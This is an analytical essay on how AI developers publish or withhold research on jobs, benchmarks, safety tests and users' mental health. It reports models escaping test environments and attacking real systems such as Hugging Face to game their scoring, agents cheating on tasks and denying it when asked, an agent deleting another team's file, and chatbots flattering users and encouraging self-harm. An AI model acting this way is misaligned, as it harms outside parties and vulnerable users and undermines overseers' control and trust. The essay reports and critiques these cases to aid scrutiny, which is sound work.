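Departures can also change a team's output without anyone ordering it. If the economists who most want to study harm become frustrated and leave, those who stay will tend to choose other subjects. Those who leave can't take OpenAI's chat logs with them, so they may be unable to finish studies that depend on the logs, whereas academics who change universities can usually finish their papers at the new one.

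### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI has continued to publish economic research since WIRED's report, including Signals, the Codex study and its data on work activities. It has also started the Economic Research Exchange, a programme for outside researchers. The allegation was specifically about findings of harm, so the number of publications can't refute it.

The study closest to the disputed subject, Chin and Richmond's *Work at the Frontier* (July 2026), examined how often people use ChatGPT for tasks that traditionally belong to someone else's occupation. It used more than 800,000 work-related messages from American users. ChatGPT assigned each message to one work activity in O\*NET, with up to nine earlier messages as context (TechInformed, *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*).

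Chin and Richmond report that 16.8% of the messages concerned another occupation's tasks. The share rises to 43.5% if one leaves out generic activities such as writing, summarising and scheduling. Out of every 1,000 messages, roughly 386 were specific to some occupation, and 168 of those concerned an occupation other than the user's. Axios, the first outlet to receive the study, put the larger figure first in *Workers are crossing job boundaries with AI, OpenAI research shows* (2026).

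Leaving out generic tasks was sensible because it should reduce the problem Bick and colleagues found, in which a lawyer who polishes a contract counts as an editor. But people probably ask ChatGPT for help mostly with things they don't already know how to do, so unfamiliar work will make up a larger share of its logs than of their working day. The 43.5% is a share of ChatGPT requests and can't be read as a share of anyone's job.

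The study also shows how much framing matters. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives the examples of a salesperson who explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst, and a marketer who fixes a website without waiting for a developer. OpenAI presents both as workers gaining new abilities, which they are, but the analyst and the developer have each lost a request. The logs can't show whether they are now short of work or glad to have a shorter queue. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that AI may change who does a piece of work, and Chatterji told Axios that the boundaries between jobs are "likely already becoming more flexible". They don't hide the possibility of harm, but the study doesn't measure it.

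Signals, the Codex study, the work-activity data and the July study all measure how people use AI. One would expect this if OpenAI were avoiding the subject of job losses, but also if its economists were relying on their main advantage, access to chat logs, which don't record layoffs. A weakness of the second explanation is that Anthropic's economists had the same kind of logs but still looked for unemployment, using a government survey that OpenAI's economists could also have used.

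On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI, after AI agents had repeatedly broken into computer systems without authorisation. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, to testify. Anthropic chose the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The witness list also included former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

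The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. It was called to discuss security, and OpenAI sent a policy official rather than one of its economists, so it was poorly suited to resolving a dispute about unpublished papers. But a legislature can ask a company on the record which studies it shelved, whereas WIRED had to rely on anonymous sources.

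### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Eleven days after the hearing, Anthropic reported that junior employees' share of its new technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, and their share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. Many companies would have kept this finding to themselves. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes these figures, notes that Anthropic had tripled in size and was still hiring more technical people than before.

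Besides the personnel records and usage logs, Wilmers and colleagues used calendars, Slack messages and the scorecards that managers fill in after job interviews, and they interviewed 17 employees (Dominguez, 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*). They could therefore compare what managers said about hiring with whom the company actually hired.

Some evidence suggests that AI caused part of the fall. In an April 2026 staff survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to a Chinese account of the study, 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. The number of junior staff also grew more slowly in roles where people used Claude for more complex work. But most managers in both groups did not report hiring fewer people because of AI. Employees also described pressure to do everything with Claude, according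 to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), and this pressure may lead managers to credit AI for decisions they would have made anyway. Another possible explanation for the fall is that Anthropic attracted more experienced applicants as it became famous.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. IT之家 reports that technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's workforce. A company that grew from 100 people with the earlier shares to 300 with the later ones would go from about 13 junior technical employees to about 24. On these rough numbers, Anthropic could have reported nearly doubling its junior technical staff. It chose to report the share, which is a better measure of how hiring priorities changed and is also more striking.

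On productivity, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. After adoption, engineers added much more code, and the company deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than people's, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The researchers acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. An engineer about to start a big project has good reason to adopt a new coding tool, and would have written more code anyway.

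Anthropic concedes that more code is not the same as a better product. The agents spent about 80% of interactive sessions waiting for a person to respond. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

### Why an awkward result can help the company that publishes it

The hiring figures are bad news for computer science graduates, but for Anthropic they are also evidence that its product can do work that companies used to give to beginners. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had noted in January that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary to attract users and investors. Two days after the workforce study appeared, Dominguez was offering newsletter subscribers a kit, with prompts for Claude, for applying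 Anthropic's measurements to their own companies.

The result also fits the warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Anthropic's own economists have been more cautious. Fortune (2026) contrasted Amodei's warning of lasting job losses with an analysis by Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the workforce study and saw no significant effect on the American labour market so far. To Anthropic's credit, it let one of its economists publicly sound less alarmed than its chief executive.

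Publishing unwelcome results can also make a company's other research more believable, but how much it should depends on how badly the results hurt the company. Reporting a drop in junior hiring loses Anthropic some goodwill but probably few sales. A finding that agents' code broke more often than people's would have done much more damage. Wilmers and colleagues looked for signs of that and found none, but outsiders can't repeat the check because the code belongs to Anthropic. They also can't tell whether Anthropic has shelved studies of its own, so the list that would help settle the dispute about OpenAI would be just as useful here.

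## Benchmarks and safety tests run or paid for by developers

Developers can influence a benchmark score without falsifying anything, and they run many of the tests meant to show whether their models are safe. Benchmarks should still be easier to check than OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies of their own chat logs, which only those companies can rerun. A benchmark's questions and scoring rule are the same whoever runs it.

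### How a developer can influence a score

A developer that pays for a benchmark may influence what it covers and when its makers can disclose the funding. If the developer can also see the questions, it can prepare its model for those kinds of problem, even without training on the answers. This can raise the model's score more than it improves the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, much as cigarette makers could lower the tar a machine measured without lowering what smokers inhaled.

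The developer also chooses the settings, such as how long the model may work on a question, how many attempts it gets and what software it can use. Reiter (2025) notes that OpenAI reported a much higher score for its model o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, than Alejandro Cuadron got when he ran the benchmark himself. Reiter writes that OpenAI had adjusted the setup in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparisons with other systems meaningless, and he calls this gaming the benchmark. That seems a little harsh, since a customer may reasonably want to know how well a model does with good software around it. But a reader who sees the score in a table beside rivals' scores will assume that every model had the same help.

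Finally, a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, as happened at Chatbot Arena.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath. Many of the problems might take specialists hours or days, and a model gets credit only for a correct final answer. The following month OpenAI presented o3, which scored just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). Earlier models had scored less than 2%.

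The public learned the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch contractor complained that mathematicians had contributed problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. The discussion also included a quote from a news article published at the launch, which reported that the problems were secret so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

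Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a "holdout" set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Google could therefore have its models tested on FrontierMath but, unlike OpenAI, could not study the problems without that permission.

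Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding publicly. It says it asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch concedes that even under the contract it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it often did not.

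In his apology, Besiroglu cited the holdout set as a safeguard that let Epoch verify results independently. But bruce, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed to a statement by Epoch's Elliot Glazer that the set did not exist yet. OpenAI had also agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. So when OpenAI announced its 25% score, outsiders had little evidence beyond its word that access to the problems had not helped.

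None of this shows that the score was inflated. A model that had memorised the solutions would probably have scored far above 25%. Subtler help, such as practice on similar problems, would be harder to detect. The holdout set could expose memorisation but would probably miss an advantage of a few percentage points. If a model with no unfair advantage solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, it should solve about 12 or 13 of the other 50, but chance alone could easily make that anything from 7 to 18, or 14% to 36%.

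Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Our World in Data (2026) now discloses the funding beside its chart of FrontierMath scores and notes that only 12 problems are public. However, OpenAI's access to the problems became public only because a contractor complained.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of many scores

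Chatbot Arena began as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. Users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. On the usual chess scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, says these ratings influence how people value billions of dollars of investment.

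The best of many scores is misleading because chance alone can raise it. Suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a model, each with a 50% chance of getting any question right on a 100-question test. As with the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, the average score is 50. A single version has about an 18.4% chance of scoring 55 or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.816¹⁰, or about 87%.

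If a company tests ten versions of a model on 100 questions, and each version has a true ability of 50, the best score will be about 58 on average. With 27 versions, it would be about 60. The company can truthfully publish either number, but if it gave the top-scoring version 100 new questions, the score would on average fall back to 50.

Versions of a model differ in ability, so picking the one with the highest score finds some real improvement as well as luck. Suppose ten versions have true abilities that average 50 points with a standard deviation of 5, and random error in the test also has a standard deviation of 5. The best version would score about 61, but its true ability would be about 55. An outsider who sees only the 61 can't tell how much of the gain is luck.

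*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models in private and submit only the score they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period the data cover. In the most extreme case, one company tested 27 private versions before a release, according to the paper's abstract. The Arena's rating method assumes a fair sample of each model's contests, and Singh and colleagues show that selective disclosure violates this assumption.

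"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a simulation in which testing ten versions of a model raised the best score by about 100 points, though the size of that effect depends on how much the simulated versions vary. The team's experiment on the real Arena is more convincing, because they entered several private versions of their own and obtained higher ratings even from identical or nearly identical models. Some team members had a stake in the results because they worked at Cohere Labs, the research arm of a company whose models compete with those of Meta and Google, but the statistical argument holds regardless of their affiliation.

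In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operators said they planned improvements as a result of the discussion, and defended the site as a scientific evaluation based on real-world uses. Private testing has a reasonable defence, since companies normally try several versions before release and votes from real users help them choose one that people like. If the Arena rates the released model only on new votes, the part of its score that came from luck should disappear, as it did in the example with 100 new questions. Publishing the number of versions tested would let readers allow for luck in the meantime.

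### When models entered real systems during tests

In safety tests, developers also choose whether to look for failures and whether to disclose them. In the summer of 2026, models being tested for hacking ability entered, or tried to enter, systems belonging to people not involved in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, all reported such incidents.

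In July, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that its models had carried out the attack. It said so publicly on 21 July.

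In its August report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The report left out the instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the models, which outsiders would need to judge how far those instructions contributed to the incident.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. A misconfiguration in a testing partner's environment had given the models internet access they were told they did not have. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so it could probably have kept the incidents private. It published its findings on 30 July, a week after it began looking.

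That first search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for a planned outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and has also worked with Claude usage data. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to a failure of the test setup than of the models, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

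The July report also described as encouraging that the newest model stopped once it had identified its target as real. When Anthropic reran that incident from different points, the model continued the attack in most cases. Judging the model by that one run was the same mistake as judging a version by its luckiest score, although Anthropic found and published this mistake itself.

AISI's security team discovered its own incident on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and it stopped the tests within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the counts are a poor basis for comparing the two models. AISI says it found no resulting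 harm.

AISI has no model to sell, but it was investigating its own decisions as well as the models' behaviour. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. AISI admits in its report that it didn't reconsider this practice quickly enough as models improved, lacked live monitoring, and set up some tasks wrongly. It also describes itself there as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", but an outsider should make that kind of judgment.

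| Incident | Who detected it | Who investigated | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face (the intrusion); OpenAI (its own models' part in it) | Hugging Face; OpenAI and its advisers; METR and Redwood Research for part of it | Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Anthropic, up to several months later | Anthropic; METR under a later agreement | Anthropic, 30 July (three) and September (the fourth) |
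| Models tested by AISI | AISI | AISI, which also planned a METR review | AISI, 4 August |

The incidents don't look like a stunt to show off powerful products, though Out-Law notes that some commentators wondered whether they were. Companies can gain from looking powerful, but Hugging Face disclosed the first incident before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and AISI gains nothing by advertising Claude. A more likely problem is that outsiders hear only about the incidents that companies look for and choose to report. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day AISI published, OpenAI disclosed two more cases of models escaping tests.

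According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log every incident and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. If outsiders could read such a log, they could compare what a company found with what it published. A list of shelved studies would similarly help settle the dispute over OpenAI's economists.

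### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of safety tests that the company writes and runs itself. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes fooling the scoring system instead of doing the job, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one test, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

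*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but small gaps mean little. Twenty-five scenarios repeated five times make at least 125 runs per model. The difference between Astra's 0.8% and the 1.1% of another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, would be less than one run in 125 and three runs in 1,000.

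AISI had tested five leading models in July for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. This sounds much worse than Gray Swan's result for Astra, but the choice of measure may explain part of the difference. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 125 runs (1 − 0.992¹²⁵), so evaluators could report that it almost never cheats or list it among the models that cheat. The two tests also used different tasks, and models may cheat more often on hacking tasks.

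Since Gray Swan is not one of the large developers, its tracker avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But a single company still makes nearly all the decisions that shape the findings, from the choice of scenarios to the definition of cheating. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the agents it counted as cheating really did. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses this kind of risk in tests whose makers hide part of the process.

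Gray Swan's tracker links to an independence policy, but the company has interests of its own. The tracker's changelog for 2 December lists a result for an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently a Gray Swan product. The same entry records a "Meta credit" on the cheating test. If Meta helped to make that test, readers who compare Meta's models with others need to know what it contributed.

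### What outside testers need from developers

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside testers, although many people question the science and the testers' independence. Testers need a company's consent to examine its unreleased models or internal records. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the tests have since resumed under new conditions, including sealed test environments and live monitoring. The conditions are sensible given the incidents, but the pause shows that a developer can halt such scrutiny on its own authority. Even AISI can switch off the developers' safeguards only because it is what it calls a trusted testing partner.

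*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, under terms that limited what the team could examine and publish. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited the team back twice after the team raised questions about the data. OpenAI chose which dates the team could examine and excluded its own response to the incident. It could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the scope and terms. The team had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, too many to read in the time available, so it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

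The investigation was still useful for anyone trying to prevent a repeat. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models that attacked Hugging Face could already produce the answers to their test and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many people had thought the models were trying to steal the answers, but better protection of the answers would not have removed the motive.

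Anthropic also had the power to veto METR's publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

A larger assessment in November gave METR much more access and the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

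Testers can also depend on developers financially. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000. Transluce, another non-profit tester, takes donations from people who work at the companies it might test. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. None came from the companies themselves, and the donors attached no restrictions. Still, these employees' wealth may depend partly on their employers' success, and a tester that gets more than a third of its income from them has reason to worry about offending them.

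Transluce's policy follows the AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman, who co-wrote the earlier paper on industry influence, traces the financial and staffing ties between the forum's members and the AI industry. For example, the head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He illustrates this with an invented tester who gives a company a favourable report in the hope of being hired. The rules would allow this, but the example is not evidence that any tester has done it.

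His argument about future access is better supported. A tester that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back, and disclosing past payments will not reveal that worry. Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in. These considerations affected some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

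A tester that depends on a company is under pressure to be lenient, so its criticism is usually stronger evidence than its reassurance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR also said, while Anthropic still controlled its access, that those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

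## OpenAI's estimates of users in mental-health crisis

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. No outside tester could have produced these estimates. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy). It also estimated that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of "potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

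OpenAI called conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare", but even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. That month Sam Altman said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI put the number at more than 900 million in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), and at 1.2 billion in September, as ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026) reports. OpenAI's February and May 2026 updates on mental health gave no new shares, so the last two columns assume the shares have not changed.

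| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 900 million | At 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |
| Emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected over a year. With 1.2 million people showing signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

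OpenAI also gave shares of messages, which are smaller than the shares of users. It put them at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicidal thinking and 0.03% for attachment. Gizmodo converted the figure for suicidal thinking into about nine million messages a week. That count includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking, while the estimate of 1.2 million users includes only explicit ones, so dividing one by the other would not give the number of messages per user.

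OpenAI deserves credit for volunteering these figures while the parents of a 16-year-old were suing it over his death. Instagram's internal research on teenagers, by contrast, reached the public through a leak. But OpenAI released the figures in an announcement about how much safer ChatGPT had become. The company has since started selling advertisements in ChatGPT, and sales reached an annual rate of $1 billion in under 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Advertising gives a company a reason to want people to keep chatting, and emotional attachment helps keep them chatting.

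### Why rare cases are hard to count

To estimate how many users are in a mental-health crisis, a company first has to define what counts as one. The definition has to distinguish someone describing their own suicide plans from a novelist writing a suicidal character, and a delusion from an unusual religious belief. The company then uses an automated detector to apply the definition to a sample of conversations. Clinicians label some of the same conversations, and the company uses their labels to find out how often the detector is wrong and correct the count.

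OpenAI has described its definitions in general terms but has not given the detector's error rates. It does report that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, not whether users were in crisis. If half the replies were desirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so even 77% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

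Because few users are in crisis, even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the detector's estimate. If 0.07% of 1,000,000 users, or 700 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them finds 630. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, it adds about 1,000 false cases. Only 39% of the people it flags are then true cases, and the raw count would give a share of 0.16%, more than twice the real one.

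A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this. Let *p* be the true share, *s* the share of true cases that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags. The total share it flags is *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). In the example, this formula gives the correct 0.07%.

Small changes in the detector's false-positive rate greatly change the estimate. Suppose OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users flagged, with no correction for errors, and its detector catches 90% of cases. If the detector wrongly flags 0.01% of other users, the true share is about 0.067%, or 530,000 people out of 800 million. If it wrongly flags 0.05%, the true share is about 0.022%, or 180,000 people. The true share could also be higher than 0.07%. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed half the cases would imply 1.1 million people. OpenAI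 doesn't state whether its figure is raw or corrected, though it warns in a footnote that even a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Clinicians could remove most false alarms by reading the conversations the detector flags, but missed cases are much harder to find. In the example, the detector misses 70 people among the roughly 998,000 it doesn't flag, so clinicians would have to review an average of about 14,000 people's conversations to find one missed case. OpenAI may not have the staff to do much of this review. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

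### How much the new model improved

OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, on 3 October. It estimated, partly from real conversations, that replies falling short of its standards were 65% to 80% less common than with the August version. It did not publish how common they were with either version. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. At nine million messages a week, the first would leave 315,000 poor replies and the second 31,500.

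OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores from the company's internal tests before and after a model update. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% in the test on delusions, psychosis and mania, and from 51% to 98% in the test on emotional reliance. Gains on two existing self-harm tests were smaller, from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%. AI models graded the replies. OpenAI built the two new tests around cases its earlier models had handled badly, so they are good for checking whether the update fixed known weaknesses but poor for finding new ones. It also used its written guides to good and bad replies both to train the model and to track its performance, so some of the gain may come from the model learning the grading criteria.

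The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because the clinicians, though recruited by OpenAI, at least applied their own training. They judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, an older model, in difficult conversations. The smaller improvement doesn't necessarily mean that they were stricter than the automated graders, because they compared the new model with a different old one. OpenAI put the 65% to 80% figure at the top of its announcement.

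OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains, this time in conversations the company had designed to resemble high-risk situations. When warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe replies by a newer model increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Readers can't add these gains to the earlier ones, because OpenAI had switched from reporting the fall in bad replies to reporting the rise in good ones. For example, if safe replies go from 60% to 90%, they rise by 50%, but unsafe replies fall by 75%.

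### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can't run OpenAI's detector on conversations that clinicians have labelled, so they can't measure its errors. They also can't tell whether the problem was getting better or worse before October 2025. DT Next's *Moral hazard*, an opinion article, criticises OpenAI for leaving out historical comparisons.

OpenAI may have had no earlier estimates to publish. Earlier in 2025, when ChatGPT was feeding some users' delusions, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress, according to a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI could still run its current detector on any older conversations it has kept. It warns that future figures may not be comparable with the current ones,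 so it would need to do something similar each time it changes its methods.

OpenAI had one early warning in March 2025, when it and the MIT Media Lab published a study with troubling findings about heavy users. According to the same investigation, OpenAI's safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months. As in the dispute over OpenAI's economists, outsiders can't tell whether people objected to the study because of its quality or its conclusion.

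The largest gap is that the 0.07% figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. OpenAI correctly points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are in crisis. Many of them may turn to ChatGPT because it is free and available at any hour. To find out whether it contributes to their illness, researchers would need to compare similar people who used it differently, for example by giving break reminders to a random half of heavy users. They would also need to know what happened to those people afterwards, such as whether they were admitted to hospital, which chat logs rarely record.

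Unlike a detector, a hospital can diagnose patients. In *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (2026), Dolan reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of such cases involved people having their first episode of psychosis. Chatbots may help trigger the illness in vulnerable people. It could also be partly coincidence, because many people now use chatbots and some of them would have developed psychosis anyway.

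### Two studies of people who reported harm

Researchers outside the companies have instead studied people who believe a chatbot harmed them. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 such people, whom they found through an advertised survey, journalists, and a support group called the Human Line Project. One of the 19 died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

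A Google model labelled the messages using 28 categories, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. The team then read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, even though they had set a strict threshold to limit false alarms. OpenAI has published no comparable check of its own detector.

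Those 69 messages make up about 0.02% of the logs, less than the 0.05% OpenAI reported for ChatGPT as a whole. The gap is probably due to different definitions, because OpenAI also counted implicit signs. It would be odd if people in the middle of a delusional crisis wrote about suicide less often than the average user.

The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages, and in all but one person's logs they claimed to have feelings or implied that they were sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. The paper also gives the last figure as 17%, apparently a mix-up with the 16.7% of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

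Moore and colleagues found delusions in all 19 of the logs they studied, which is expected because they left out logs with no apparent delusions. They also had no comparison group of contented users. If chatbots flatter those users just as much, flattery alone can't explain why the people in the study came to harm. The study also can't test the improvement OpenAI claimed, because 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

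*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covered a larger group in less detail. It analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project collected through an online form, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners and friends. Raters with clinical experience found delusions in 102 of the reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. More than half of the 185 reports described social isolation, and a third described the breakdown of a relationship. Four second-hand reports described a death by suicide.

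Pairs of raters agreed on whether delusions were present in only 71% of reports, before a third rater settled disagreements. People had written these reports specifically to describe the harm, so there is little reason to expect a detector to recognise delusions easily in ordinary chat. The form may also have influenced the results, because it asked relatives directly whether the person had said the AI was conscious and whether they had isolated themselves. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions, and isolation was one of the most common outcomes.

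In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that this followed the update that made ChatGPT too flattering, but that chatbot use was also growing. The form opened in August 2025, and people are probably more likely to report recent events.

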